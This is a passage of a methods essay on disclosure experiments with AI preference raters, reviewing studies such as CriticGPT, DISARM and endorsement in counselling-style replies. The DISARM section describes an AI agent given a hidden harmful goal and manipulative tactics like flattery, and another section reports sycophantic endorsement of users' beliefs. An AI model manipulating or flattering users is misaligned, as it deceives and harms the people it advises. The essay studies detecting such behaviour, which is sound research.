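Another part of the study resembles a disclosure experiment. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called "flawless." When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had identified a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater lowered the rating that much for only 6% of "flawless" answers.

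The 18-point difference does not isolate the effect of disclosure, because the two figures cover different answers. The 24% applies only to answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, and those were probably worse than average. If CriticGPT had reported problems in a quarter of all answers, the ones reviewers marked down would make up 6% of the total, the same as without critiques. A fair comparison would use only answers with a reported problem and show the critique to a random half of the reviewers.

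The other 76% of cases are just as hard to interpret. The reviewers may have knowingly discounted a real flaw because they thought it minor, or they may have rejected a false criticism. Someone would have to check every critique to find out.

False criticisms are common enough to matter. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) had five AI models review flawed claims, and one researcher checked 100 of the reviews by hand. Forty-four identified the actual flaw, and the other 56 all raised a different concern. If a critic objects to everything, raters can't tell from an objection alone whether an output is flawed, so they have to judge whether the particular complaint is right.

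Experts don't always detect flaws. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in some of the assessments. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct assessments. Adjusting for false alarms gives a detection rate of about 38%.

The experts revised their own ratings of the videos in 21% of cases when the AI was wrong and 17% when it was right, so they often recognised an error without changing their rating. That can be sensible, because an expert whose rating was already right has no reason to change it. But experimenters who use AI critiques to disclose flaws should ask raters whether they believe the critique, as well as which output they prefer. Checking beforehand that the critiques are correct is safer still, since a rater who rejects the payment function because of a bug that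 doesn't exist has not reacted to the copied rule.

### Flagging manipulation during a conversation

Specific disclosure can also change what people believe. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked an AI agent for advice. The agent had a harmful hidden goal, such as steering someone towards high-risk decisions when they asked about managing money. It could use 17 manipulative tactics, including flattery and appeals to authority.

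The control group of 250 people saw an ordinary chat window, and the other 238 used an interface called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, the DISARM group saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, along with the type of pressure in its latest reply. From then on, a small tag marked each manipulative reply as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. People who opened a tagged reply saw the relevant phrase highlighted, the name of the tactic, an explanation of how it might be affecting them, and the hidden goal it might serve. A summary counted the tactics used so far.

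Participants rated how true they thought a statement on the topic was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. The control group's ratings moved 15.3 points towards the agent's goal, and the DISARM group's moved 3.3. After adjustment for topic, the difference was 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3). This effect on belief is much clearer than that of the general labels on a flattering chatbot.

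We can't attribute the difference between the two studies to specific wording alone. DISARM combined a compulsory notice, a tutorial, tags, explanations and a summary, and Smith and colleagues did not test these parts separately. They also had no group that saw only a general warning. Finally, their agent tried to change people's minds, whereas the flattering chatbot mostly agreed with its users.

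Smith and colleagues told the agent to back off when a participant resisted. People who pushed back after seeing a tag may therefore have faced less manipulation in the rest of the conversation, and the change in the agent's behavior could also account for some of the 12 points.

No participants saw the tags on an honest conversation, either. They may have learned to discount the manipulative passages, or they may have begun to distrust everything the agent said. They did rate it as less capable as well as less ethical. Testing a group that saw similar tags on sound advice would show how much of the resistance was indiscriminate.

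The agent chose its tactic before writing each reply, and DISARM tagged the tactic from that plan, an advantage that real products would lack. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed with each other only moderately, and an AI classifier's labels showed little agreement with either researcher's. An experimenter who plants a flaw in code has a similar advantage, because they already know what the flaw is.

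DISARM also provides some evidence that disclosure works better early. After the conversation, both groups learned about the agent's hidden goal and rated its advice again. The control group still rated the advice more favourably than the DISARM group did, by 0.34 to 0.51 standard deviations. An early disclosure may prevent a good impression that a late one only partly removes, but the DISARM group had also seen far more detail, so timing may not be the whole reason. Telling raters about the copied rule only after they have admired the payment function for ten minutes may have less effect than telling them at the start.

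### More confidence without better judgement

People's confidence in their beliefs rose by about 11 points out of 100 both with and without DISARM, even though the agent had misled one group more than the other. An experimenter therefore can't use raters' confidence to check whether a disclosure has informed them.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem when people had time to check an AI's answers. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants estimated the probability of each answer, read GPT-4's answer, and estimated again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes before giving their final estimates.

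They knew the AI was right most of the time but not always. Its actual accuracy was 75%. One group also received six AI-written research suggestions for checking each answer.

The suggestions did not help. Accuracy was 73% in the group that received them and 74% in the group that didn't, about the same as if both had accepted every AI answer without checking. The quality of the suggestions may be part of the reason. Subject experts reviewed the suggestions for questions the AI had answered wrongly and thought that, on average, only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

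Participants' own research made them more confident in the AI's answer, even when that answer was wrong. The increase was smaller for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value. But participants often treated a failure to find contrary evidence as support for the answer. One who became more confident in a wrong answer wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

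Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. That is plausible, but everyone in the study saw the AI's answer before doing any research. Without a comparison group that researched the questions first, we can't rule out that the most accessible web pages supported the wrong answer.

In a smaller experiment with an older model, the same researchers showed people AI-written arguments for both answers. People were 73% accurate with the arguments and 69% accurate without them, while the AI alone was 75% accurate.

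Whether help improves judgement depends partly on whether the help is right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence, and some of them saw its two most likely answers. Seeing these answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had answered correctly. On questions it had got wrong, the gain of 5.3 points was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

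Given these results, telling raters only that a flaw exists seems especially risky. Ruth might search the payment function, find a harmless oddity, and become convinced it is the flaw. She would then report high confidence and count as informed without knowing about the copied rule. A better check is to ask her what would go wrong if the shop changed its discount and a developer updated only the code for new orders. She can answer correctly only if she knows the other copies exist.

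## Comparing experts with novices

Some raters can spot a flaw without a disclosure, as an experienced programmer may spot the copied rule at a glance. If experts notice a flaw that novices miss, the experts' unaided choices show roughly what novices would choose if they knew about it. Nobody has to write a message about the flaw, and a company that records its raters' backgrounds could make the comparison with ratings it already has. But an experimenter can't randomly assign expertise, and experts may differ from novices in more than what they notice.

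### Why experts might choose differently

Suppose 70% of novices prefer the payment function to its rival, but only 45% of experts do. If every expert noticed the copied rule, and if experts and novices want the same things from code, then about 25% of novices choose the function only because they don't know about the rule.

But experts and novices may also have different tastes. Experts read complicated code easily, so the function's plain layout matters less to them, and they might prefer the rival even if the function had no flaw. Both groups should therefore also compare the repaired version with the rival. If 80% of novices but only 50% of experts choose the repaired version, the groups differ by 30 points even when there is no flaw to notice. In that case, the 25-point gap is no evidence that novices missed the flaw.

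The repaired version can't show whether experts and novices have different stakes in the code. An expert who maintains online shops may picture herself doing the repair, while a novice expects never to see the code again. Even if both knew about the copies and expected the same ten hours of work, the expert would mind more. Paying every rater to come back and change the discount later brings the stakes closer together but doesn't make them equal, since experts will probably finish sooner.

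Professional norms are harder to deal with. Many programmers learn never to write the same rule twice, and some would reject the function on principle, even for a shop that never changes its prices. Novices might still accept it after learning about the copies. An experimenter who treated the experts' choices as the informed ones would then attribute to ignorance a difference that came from professional norms.

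### Pharmacists and headache remedies

In *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2015) compared experts with novices to study why Americans pay extra for well-known brands. In 2013, the pharmacy chain CVS charged $6.29 for 100 Bayer aspirin tablets and $1.99 for 100 of its own, which had the same dose of the same active ingredient. People who buy Bayer may wrongly think it works better, or they may know the tablets are equivalent and find the familiar name worth the money.

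American households scanned the barcodes of their purchases at home between 2004 and 2011, and the researchers combined these records with surveys about the shoppers' jobs and knowledge. One survey asked for the active ingredients of five headache remedies. The average respondent got 59% right and pharmacists got 89%.

The average consumer chose a national brand of headache remedy 26% of the time, compared with 9% for pharmacists. If pharmacists choose as any informed shopper would, about 17 of the 26 percentage points come from consumers' mistakes and 9 from a preference that informed shoppers share. The 9% may overstate that preference, because other members of a pharmacist's household also shop. Among the few pharmacists who lived alone, the figure was 5%.

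Pharmacists differ from other people in many ways, and much of the paper deals with those differences:

- Shops vary in price and selection, so Bronnenberg and colleagues compared purchases from the same chain, region and quarter, and only between products that matched in ingredient and form.
- Richer households buy fewer store brands, which could hide part of the effect of expertise. The researchers adjusted for income. They also looked at lawyers, who are highly educated but have no medical training, and found that they bought fewer store brands than physicians or pharmacists.
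- Pharmacists may get free samples or staff discounts. But among shoppers without a current job, those who had been pharmacists or physicians still bought store brands 14 points more often than others did.
- Pharmacists and physicians might simply be thrifty. If so, they should also buy cheap salt and sugar, and they were no more likely to do so than anyone else.

After these adjustments, store brands' share of headache remedy purchases was 15 percentage points higher among pharmacists and physicians than among other shoppers. The gap shrank to 3 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, among shoppers who knew all the ingredients and firmly believed store brands were just as safe. That suggests the experts' knowledge explains the gap, rather than something else about them. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people who firmly believe store brands are just as safe will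 mostly buy them whatever their job.

The results for chefs are less clear. Chefs bought store brands for 77% of their salt, sugar and baking soda, compared with 60% for the average consumer, and the gap was 12 points after adjustment. However, chefs were also 11 points more likely to buy store-brand headache remedies, which have no obvious connection to their work. Bronnenberg and colleagues suggest that some of the chefs' knowledge carries over. Chefs may instead be more willing to buy store brands in general, in which case little of the 12-point gap reflects their knowledge of cooking ingredients.

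Across 241 kinds of food and drink, being a chef lowered the chance of buying a national brand by only 2% on average. So for most groceries, people who know food well pay for the brand about as often as everyone else, and ignorance can't be the main reason brands sell.

Experimenters who compare expert and novice raters can also use the salt-and-sugar check, by adding comparisons in which programming knowledge should make no difference, such as two versions of a thank-you letter. If programmers and novices disagree just as much about the letters, their disagreement about the payment function may not come from the copied rule.

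Bronnenberg and colleagues also argue that any remaining difference in taste would make them underestimate the effect of knowledge. Physicians probably care more than most people about the quality of medicine, which would push them towards national brands if those were better. With code, the comparison may well overstate the effect of novices' ignorance, because programmers' distaste for repetition adds to the gap between experts and novices.

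### Crowdworkers and false answers

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) compared how two groups of raters judged AI answers with deliberate flaws. GPT-4 wrote 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions. Some were short, some had mistakes in the English and some contained false statements. One false answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day. The researchers checked the answers by hand and edited those that lacked the intended flaw.

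The raters saw two answers at a time and picked the better one or declared a tie. Wu and Aji turned these choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Elo works like the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale. A 100-point lead corresponds to a 64% share of wins, counting each tie as half a win.

| Answer | Crowdworkers' rating | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
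| One minor factual error, about 100 words | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |

Crowdworkers and experts disagree about whether a long answer full of errors is better than a short, correct one. Based on these ratings, crowdworkers would prefer the long answer about 58% of the time, and experts about 31%.

By itself, this result doesn't show whether the crowdworkers missed the errors or just cared more about length. A second round of ratings helps, because raters judged accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. For accuracy, the crowdworkers rated the short correct answers and the short answers with major errors almost equally, at 963 and 955. The experts rated them 1040 and 787. So the crowdworkers mostly failed to recognise the errors, and their overall choices don't show how they would have weighed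 errors they knew about. Wu and Aji told neither group where the errors were.

The 20 experts each had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, but they weren't specialists in the topics. They spent about two minutes on each comparison, while crowdworkers could submit after 20 seconds. Doubting the advice about coffee doesn't require a degree, so the experts may have done better because they read more carefully. Their ratings are also imprecise, since they judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons and each version appeared in about 33 of those.

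To study the effect of knowledge, an experimenter should give experts and novices the same time and pay. Testing knowledge directly, as the quiz on active ingredients did, also helps, because a job title or degree is a poor guide to whether someone can spot a copied rule. The quiz should come after the rating task and use different code.

### Missing a behaviour and misjudging it

Even when novices answer a direct question about a flaw, their average score may not show whether they missed it or underrated its severity. Suppose they score the repetition in the payment function from 0 (none) to 4 (severe), and their average is 1. A quarter of them may have seen the copied rule and given it a 4 while the rest missed it and gave it a 0, or all of them may have seen it and given it a 1. In the first case, most raters need someone to point out the rule. In the second, they may need to learn what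 problems it causes.

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by first asking raters whether a behaviour was present and, if they said yes, how strong it was from 1 to 4. They studied replies by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to people who had posted about their troubles on Reddit. Their main concern was *endorsement*, meaning agreement with the poster's view of what caused a problem or who was to blame. For instance, a reply might state as fact that a friend doesn't respect the poster, when the poster only suspects it. Such a reply feels supportive but may reinforce a mistaken belief. Any harm would come later, and the researchers did not measure whether any occurred.

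Two raters from a university's professional counselling programme assessed the same 60 replies. Ninety-four American adults recruited online, the *lay raters*, assessed these and 30 more, with about three people per reply. Both trained raters found endorsement in 30 instances, counting three kinds separately in each reply. The majority of the lay raters for each reply also found endorsement in 18 of the 30, or 60% (95% confidence interval 42% to 75%). Where both trained raters found no endorsement, the lay majority agreed 86% of the time (the *specificity*), a false alarm rate of 14%.

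Correcting the 60% for false alarms gives a detection rate of about 53% for a majority vote, which cancels out some individual mistakes. If three equally able raters judge independently, these figures imply that one rater has a detection rate of only about 43%. The checklist also asked the lay raters about endorsement, so people who simply pick the better reply probably notice endorsement even less often.

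The trained raters are not a perfect standard either. Their agreement on endorsement was only 0.40, where 0 is chance. Chi and colleagues counted only the instances on which both raters agreed, so they probably kept the clearest ones. Their rubric also fails to separate presence from strength in places. For one kind of endorsement, the lowest level of strength is labeled "No endorsement", so a rater who saw none could have answered "absent" or "present, level 1".

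The lay raters also scored how helpful each reply was, from 0 to 4. GPT-5.6 had answered every post three times, once without special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. The friend replies endorsed more than the therapist replies and offered fewer other ways of seeing the situation. Yet the average scores were similar, at 2.73 without special instructions, 2.87 for the friend replies and 2.78 for the therapist replies.

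Chi and colleagues describe this as a blind spot in preference-based ratings, but the similar scores are weaker evidence of one than they seem. Across all of the roughly 9,000 replies, the kind of endorsement that differed most between the two personas was only 13 percentage points more common in the friend's replies than in the therapist's. If every rater had noticed it and deducted a whole point, the friend's average would have dropped by 0.13 relative to the therapist's. The researchers estimated that the friend scored 0.10 higher, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.27, so they could easily have missed a drop of that size. (The gap in endorsement may have been larger among the 90 replies that people rated, because the researchers deliberately included more strongly endorsing ones.) Comparing the scores of replies with and without endorsement would be a better test than comparing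 personas.

Neither result shows what lay raters would prefer if someone told them about the endorsement. They might rate the reply lower, or they might rate it higher, and Chi and colleagues accept that endorsement can be right, for example when someone really has suffered an injustice. The trained raters' answers don't show this either, because those raters recorded what each reply did, not which one they preferred.

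### Experts who let errors stand

An expert can have all the evidence of an error in view and still not correct it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with five answers, next to a list that marked each answer right or wrong. The exercise came with a proposed score of 5 out of 10, which the researchers attributed at random to a colleague or to an AI system. The list showed four right answers to some teachers and one to others, so the fair score was 8 for the first group and 2 for the second.

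The teachers then gave their own score. Anyone who left the 5 in place was three points off. When the proposed score was too harsh, teachers were off by an average of 1.38 points if it came from a colleague and 1.58 points if it came from the AI. After adjustment for the teachers' backgrounds, the AI label increased the average error by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the proposed score was too generous, the average error was 1.93 points with a colleague's score and 1.81 with the AI's, a difference that could easily be chance.

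So whichever label they saw, the teachers left about half or more of the error in place. This makes it harder to treat experts' unaided choices as informed, but it doesn't show whether the teachers missed the error. Some may not have counted the right answers. Others may have counted them and deferred to the proposed score, or thought that a mark shouldn't depend on a simple count. The AI label could have changed how closely teachers looked at the evidence, even though the evidence itself was the same. Asking them afterwards how many of the five answers were right, with the exercise out of sight, would help, because a teacher who gave a 6 but remembered four right answers had seen the evidence.

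Goulas and colleagues think that teachers didn't change the harsh AI scores because they believed the AI was competent. But they also report that teachers considered the AI less able than the human grader in both situations, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The study had no comparison group of non-teachers, so we can't say whether teaching experience helped.

Another study suggests that experts sometimes do no better than lay people. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked physicians whether to give an invented treatment to patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to it. The physicians trusted the classifications although they had the information to correct them. In a second experiment, they didn't realise that the treatment had no effect. The online publication DHInsights reports that these results closely matched those of an earlier study with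 lay people.

Because the treatment was invented, the physicians' medical knowledge did not help them notice that treated patients recovered no more often than untreated ones. Noticing this required keeping track of outcomes. Similarly, pharmacists had no advantage with sugar. An expert comparison works only if the experts' knowledge helps them see the specific flaw being tested. For the payment function, the experimenter should therefore look for people who have maintained code through changes in its rules, which someone who writes excellent graphics software may never have done.

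### Telling both groups

An experimenter can tell a random half of each group about the flaw, rather than assume that experts notice it. Suppose separate raters judge the repaired version, and the shares of raters who prefer the payment function to its rival are as follows.

| | Repaired version | Flawed version, not told | Flawed version, told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 80% | 70% | 40% |
| Experts | 80% | 45% | 38% |

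Disclosure lowers the novices' preference by 30 points and the experts' by 7. The detection formula gives 25% for the novices and 35/42, or 83%, for the experts, so most of the experts had already seen the rule, unlike most of the novices.

The right-hand column tests the simple comparison's assumption that experts and novices want the same things. When both groups are told about the rule, 40% of novices and 38% of experts choose the function. Disclosure therefore shrinks the gap between the groups from 25 points to 2, which is good evidence that they differed in what they had noticed and hardly at all in what they wanted. The experts' unaided 45% is also close to the novices' 40% after disclosure, so an experimenter without a disclosed group would have reached roughly the right answer.

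Such a test needs a fair number of experts. With 200 raters for each percentage, the 95% confidence interval for the 23-point figure is about ±13 points. The interval for the 2-point difference between the informed groups is about ±10 points, so the experimenter could not rule out a moderate difference in taste.

### When novices know about the flaw but not how serious it is

In another version of this example, only 15% of the experts who hear about the copied rule choose the function, instead of 38%, and everything else stays the same.

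The detection rate for experts falls to 35/65, or 54%. Nearly half the experts missed the rule, so their unaided 45% is no longer a good estimate of even their own informed choice. An experimenter who compared only uninformed experts with uninformed novices would have seen 45% and 70% in both cases and could not have told the cases apart.

Informed novices now choose the function 25 points more often than informed experts. Both groups have read the same sentence, perhaps "The discount rule appears in four places." An expert who has spent a weekend hunting for a forgotten copy knows that someone changing the rule could miss one, while a novice may think the duplication only means a little extra typing. Many novices may therefore be knowingly discounting a cost they have badly underestimated.

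People buying headache remedies can also know a fact without knowing what it means. Bronnenberg and colleagues cite a 1983 experiment in which Cox, Coney and Ruppe told consumers that national and store brands had similar active ingredients. This had no discernible effect on what the consumers chose, although pharmacists, who know it well, rarely buy the national brand. In Bronnenberg and colleagues' own data, shoppers who could name every active ingredient bought store brands about 15 percentage points more often than shoppers with the same views on safety who could name none. Firmly believing that store brands were just as safe was associated with a further 21 points. Some shoppers may have adopted that belief to justify buying the cheaper product, but the figures are consistent with the idea that knowing the ingredient affects what people buy only if they draw a conclusion from it. The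 researchers also note that pharmacists know more facts than other shoppers and know which ones matter.

Underestimated cost is only one possible reason for the 25-point difference. The experts may follow a rule against repetition, or they may have more to lose from a repair. The equal 80% for the repaired version doesn't exclude these explanations, because it shows only that the groups like the function equally well without the flaw.

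To find out, the experimenter can ask informed raters in both groups how likely a failure is and how many hours the repair would take. If novices say half an hour and experts say ten hours, the disclosure didn't convey the cost to both groups. The experimenter can then give new raters from both groups the written cost estimate along with the location of the copies. If novices then choose the function about 15% of the time, they had lacked information about severity, and the original 30-point drop was only part of the 55-point drop that full information would produce. If they understand and believe the estimate but stay near 40%, their preferences differ from those of the experts.

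The written estimate may also change the experts' preference, because someone who has been through one terrible repair can overestimate how often such repairs happen. If the estimate puts the expected loss at one hour and experts had assumed ten, their share could rise from 15% towards the novices' 40%. In that case, the novices' first reaction to the copied rule would have been more accurate than the experts'.

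## Ruling out other explanations for the result

If informed raters choose the payment function about as often as uninformed ones, they may know about the copied rule and accept it, but they may also have skipped the message, doubted it or thought the flaw trivial. If they choose it much less often, they may not have noticed the flaw until they read the message, or they may be trying to please the experimenter. The experimenter can test most of these explanations, but must plan the extra groups and questions before the rating begins.

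### Whether raters took the message in

After informed raters have chosen, the experimenter can hide the code and the message and ask a few questions.

| Question | Revealing answer | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| How many parts of the function contain the discount rule? | "One" | The rater didn't read the message |
| How likely is it that this function really repeats the rule? | "20%" | The rater didn't believe it |
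| What happens if a developer updates only the code for new orders? | "Every order gets the new discount" | The rater didn't understand it |
| How long would it take to trace and fix the error? | "Five minutes" | The rater underestimates the harm |

If 70% of the raters with poor answers choose the function but only 42% of those with good answers do, the preference persists mainly among raters who didn't take in the message.

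Dropping the raters who fail these questions can create a false effect. Suppose a fifth of all raters are careless and choose the function 90% of the time, the rest choose it 65% of the time, and disclosure changes nobody's mind. The function's share is then 70% in both groups. If the experimenter drops the careless raters from only the informed group, the share there falls to 65% but stays at 70% in the uninformed group. Disclosure would then seem to have lowered the function's share by 5 percentage points.

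One solution is to give the uninformed group an equally long message about something harmless, ask a similar question about it, and drop the raters in both groups who answer their question wrong. Another is to keep every rater and divide the result by the share of informed raters who understood the message. If the function's share falls by 8 points and 80% of informed raters understood the message, the fall among those who understood is 8/0.8, or 10 points. This assumes that the message had no effect on the others.

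### Loyalty to an earlier choice

People who have already picked the payment function may stand by it to avoid looking inconsistent. To check this, the experimenter can have one group choose, read the disclosure and choose again, while another group reads the disclosure before making its only choice. If 62% of the first group pick the function in their final choice, compared with 40% of the second, then having chosen it earlier makes people more likely to stick with it. The lightbulb experiment included a similar check and found no such effect.

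Researchers disagree about how much measuring the same people repeatedly distorts survey results. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston found little sign of distortion in 2021 and recommended repeated measurement whenever possible. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* objects that this advice rests on six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly professional survey-takers. Paid raters are professionals too, so the advice may suit them better than the general public. But a message between two identical questions makes the purpose of the experiment obvious, so separate groups are safer, even though they require more raters.

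### Benefits that come with the flaw

Daniel accepts the copied rule partly because he likes the function's plain layout. To find out how many raters are like him, the experimenter can ask informed raters to choose between the flawed function and a repaired one. Some see a repair that keeps the layout, and others see one that loses it by moving the rule into a separate function. If 95% choose the repair that keeps the layout and only 50% choose the other, many raters dislike the copied rule but put up with it to keep the layout. They are still knowingly discounting the flaw, even though they care about it.

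### Raters who already knew

Disclosure can also have little effect on the raters who care most, because people whose decisions depend on a fact have good reason to find it out before an experimenter mentions it.

Economists have run many experiments in which they give people information and observe what they do, on subjects from finance to health, as Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart (2021), in *Designing Information Provision Experiments*, describe. To estimate how strongly a belief affects behaviour, they typically compare the change in behaviour with the change in belief. Balla-Elliott (2025), in *Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments*, shows that the usual methods give more weight to people whose beliefs changed more. In his model, a person who believed $x$ and hears the figure $s$ ends up believing

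$$x + \alpha\,(s - x)$$

where $\alpha$ is larger for people who are less sure of what they believed before. People who had looked into the matter change their beliefs only slightly, so they count for little in the estimate, even if the belief matters enormously to them.

Suppose half of the raters maintain online shops. They already expect that developers will lose 0.8 hours to repairs on a function like this, and each additional hour would lower their chance of choosing it by 50 percentage points. The other raters expect no repairs, and each additional hour would lower their chance by only 10 points. All the raters then read and believe a disclosure that the expected loss is one hour.

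| | Change in expected loss | Effect of a full hour | Fall in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop maintainers | 0.2 hours | 50 points | 10 points |
| Other raters | 1 hour | 10 points | 10 points |

Preference falls by 10 points while the average expected loss rises by 0.6 hours, so raters seem to lower their preference by about 17 points per expected hour lost, but the true average is 30. If the maintainers had already expected to lose exactly one hour, disclosure would not have changed their choices, even though they mind the flaw five times as much as the other raters do. Comparing the flawed version with the repaired one would still show how much they mind the flaw, because they would choose the repaired version far more often.

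Balla-Elliott's remedy is to estimate the effect separately for people who learn at similar rates, or whose beliefs changed by similar amounts, and then count each person equally. When he applied it to six published studies, the estimated effect grew in five. In a study of how expected earnings influence students' choice of major, it rose from 0.32 to 0.87, though the new figure is imprecise (standard error 0.33). In the sixth study, about willingness to join a protest, it shrank from 0.68 to 0.18, and both figures are imprecise. So the people who care most are often, but not always, the ones who learn least.

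To use this method with AI ratings, the experimenter needs to know what raters believed beforehand. Asking raters about copied rules would reveal the flaw. Asking how many hours of repairs they expect from a function like this reveals less, but it may still make them more watchful, so the uninformed group has to answer it too.

### Changing the severity and the delay

Raters who understood and believed the message may accept the flaw because the repair is far off, or for another reason, such as the plain layout. To test whether the delay is the reason, the experimenter has to change only the delay.

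Suppose four groups of informed raters each read one version of the cost estimate. In every version, the same failure is certain to happen and the same developer has to repair it. Only the length and date of the repair differ. The table shows the share of each group that chooses the payment function.

| | Failure this week | Failure in three years |
|---|---|---|
| Four-hour repair | 58% | 66% |
| Ten-hour repair | 40% | 58% |

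When the repair takes ten hours, the later date raises the function's share by 18 points. Raters' liking for the layout can't explain this difference, because the layout is the same in both groups. The chance of failure and the developer's identity can't explain it either. If the share had been 58% at both dates, raters would have been accepting the flaw for some reason other than the later date.

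The 18-point difference between 58% and 40% in the first column shows that raters took the size of the cost into account. If the length of the repair had made no difference, they could have been ignoring the estimate or rejecting any output with a flaw.

A ten-hour repair in three years and a four-hour repair this week lead to the same share, 58%. If raters value each hour equally apart from its date, they are treating the later hours as worth 40% as much, which corresponds to a discount rate of about 36% a year:

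$$\left(\frac{1}{1.36}\right)^3 \approx 0.4$$

Discounted at 5% a year, ten hours three years from now would count as 8.6 hours today, so these raters would be weighting the delay heavily.

But people may not accept that everything else is equal. A rater can read that the failure is certain and still assume the shop will replace the function within three years. The experimenter should therefore ask each group how likely the failure is and who will repair it. If raters who read the later date give a lower probability, some of the 18 points come from doubt that the failure will happen.

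### Answers meant to please the experimenter

Suppose disclosure lowers the function's share from 70% to 40%. Raters may have rejected the function because they guessed the experimenter wanted them to. Such demand effects are hard to spot, because a rater who is trying to please the experimenter makes the same choice as one who dislikes the copied rule.

de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, developed a way to limit how much of a result they could explain. They told some participants that they expected them to do more of something, such as work or invest, than they normally would, and told others that they expected less. If participants want to comply with such hints, and the pressure they already feel is weaker than the hints, then what they would do without any pressure lies somewhere between the averages of these two groups.

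In experiments with about 19,000 people and 11 tasks, the range between groups given a mild hint averaged 0.13 standard deviations. A blunter request, which began "You will do us a favor if you", widened it to 0.6. When a choice splits people evenly, those ranges equal about 6.5 and 30 percentage points. A factual message about a copied rule is probably closer to the mild hint, so experimenter demand alone is unlikely to produce a 30-point fall in preference, though it could produce a 5-point one.

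An experimenter can also test whether raters are just trying to please by pushing them in the direction that would hide the result. The experimenter would tell uninformed raters that they are expected to choose the function less often than usual, and informed raters that they are expected to choose it more often. If 65% of uninformed raters and 46% of informed raters still choose it, a desire to please is not a good explanation for the remaining 19-point difference.

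In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) tested whether three expected effects would survive blunt requests to act against them. Their three samples comprised 236 students and nearly 1,500 online workers. In one task, students decided how much of $20 to give to a food bank, which received an average of $8.92 without matching and $17.54 when the researchers doubled the donations. Asking for smaller gifts with matching and larger ones without it reduced the difference from $8.62 to $6.20. All three effects survived such requests in every sample.

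The exception was the fourth comparison, which tested whether people put aside more money for later if the earlier payment is tomorrow rather than today. Previous research had found no difference, but opposing requests produced one in both online samples. So even when disclosure has no real effect on raters, their wish to please the experimenter could produce a small fall in preference that makes it look as if they had missed the flaw.

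Demand effects can also push answers away from the hypothesis. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 effects from 52 studies and found that hints about the hypothesis moved answers towards it by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. But the range expected for an individual effect ran from 0.89 towards the hypothesis to 0.46 away from it. Some raters might therefore choose the payment function because they resent being steered away from it, which could hide a real fall in how often raters choose it.

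Small demand effects may only show that raters are inattentive. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, argued that online surveys are robust to these effects, and tested this with more than 12,000 participants. *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019), a blog post, discusses another explanation, from a researcher called Sood, that participants are too inattentive to be influenced. Such raters would also overlook a disclosure.

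But inattention can't explain every such result. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025), only some of the 2,254 participants read the hypothesis. Reading it changed their beliefs about what the researchers were testing, so they had taken it in, but there was no evidence that it changed their answers.

Careful design usually deals with the problem, according to *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026). Each rater should make a single comparison and not know that other groups read something else. Afterwards, the experimenter can ask raters what they think the study was about. The World Bank's Development Impact blog describes a disguised follow-up, in which a different organisation contacts the same people for an apparently unrelated reason. For AI ratings, another team could wait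 a week and then send the raters an ordinary job that includes a new function with a copied rule. If the informed raters still mark it down, they probably aren't trying to please the first team.

### Alarm at any mention of a flaw

Some raters may reject an output just because somebody has found a problem in it. In the lightbulb study, the pure nudge assumption excludes such reactions, but an experimenter can measure them by disclosing a flaw that nobody should care about.

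Suppose a comment in the repaired function misspells "discount". Without any message, 80% of raters choose this function over its rival. When raters read about the misspelling in the same format as the real disclosure, 72% choose it. Alarm, or a wish to please, has lowered the share by 8 points. If these reactions have the same effect after the real disclosure, about 22 of the 30 points lost there reflect the copied rule itself. But if the message about the misspelling had lowered the share by 28 points, the experiment would have shown almost nothing about the copied rule.

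The misspelling should appear in the repaired version, because raters who get a message about the flawed version might look through its code and find the copied rule. Separate raters should also confirm that the misspelling is trivial, since a programmer may take it as a sign of careless work.

A trivial flaw may cause less alarm than a serious one, so the 8 points are only a rough guide. The graded repair times provide a further check, because raters reacting only to alarm would reject the function equally often whether the repair took four hours or ten.

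### How many ratings the test needs

To detect a fall from 60% to 50%, the experimenter needs about 385 ratings in each group. This follows from the usual standards of a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist and an 80% chance of finding one that does, known as 80% *power*:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.6\times0.4+0.5\times0.5)}{0.10^2} \approx 385$$

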